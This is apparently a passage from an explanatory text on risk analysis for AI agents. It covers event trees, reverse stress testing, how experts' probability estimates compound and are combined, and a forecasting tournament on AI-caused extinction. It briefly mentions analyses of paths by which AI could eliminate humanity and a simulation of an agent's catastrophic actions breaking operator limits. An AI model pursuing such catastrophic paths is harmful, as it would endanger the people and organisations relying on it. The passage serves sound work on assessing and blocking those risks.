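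Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply the same kind of step-by-step analysis to extreme outcomes but decline to give probabilities. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one step does not support the whole path. Blocking an essential step makes that path less likely, but an analyst must also look for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before making a claim about the overall risk. In the payment example, better training for the reviewer would block many fraudulent messages but would not stop any payments to the altered account.

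Analysts can look for missing paths with *reverse stress testing*, a method banks use. They start with the failure of the whole institution and ask what could have caused it. An analyst who starts from "the company paid a stranger" might well think of the supplier records. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the method for agents because analysts cannot list the dangerous scenarios in advance. They also found that scenarios in which only one thing goes wrong may be too narrow. In their simulation, raising the chance of a catastrophic action broke only one of the operator's limits, but moderately worsening every factor at once broke all of them, by factors of 1.5 to 2.3.

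Experts also disagree about the probabilities, and errors in their estimates compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If each true probability in the payment example could be half or twice the estimate, the expected loss could be anywhere from $2,500 to $640,000. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a more likely range is $10,000 to $160,000. But one expert often supplies all four numbers, and an expert who is too optimistic about the agent may also be too optimistic about the reviewer.

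The result also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. If three experts estimate a probability at 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent, the average is 3.7 per cent and the median is 1 per cent. The average depends almost entirely on the most worried expert, whereas the median would still be 1 per cent if she had said 90. Reporting all three answers is more honest than either summary, although it leaves the operator to decide whom to believe.

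Experts can still disagree widely after long discussion. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for forecasters with strong records on other questions was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly narrowed the gap. Extinction is an extreme case because there are no past examples to learn from. Estimates of payment fraud should be better, and a company can replace them with its own records after a year or two.

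An event tree can help an operator choose between safeguards even when its total is unreliable. If a new procedure halves the reviewer's error rate, it halves the loss from fraudulent messages whether 100 or 10,000 of them arrive. Requiring the company to telephone a supplier before paying any new or changed account could stop both kinds of loss, provided the number does not come from the altered records.
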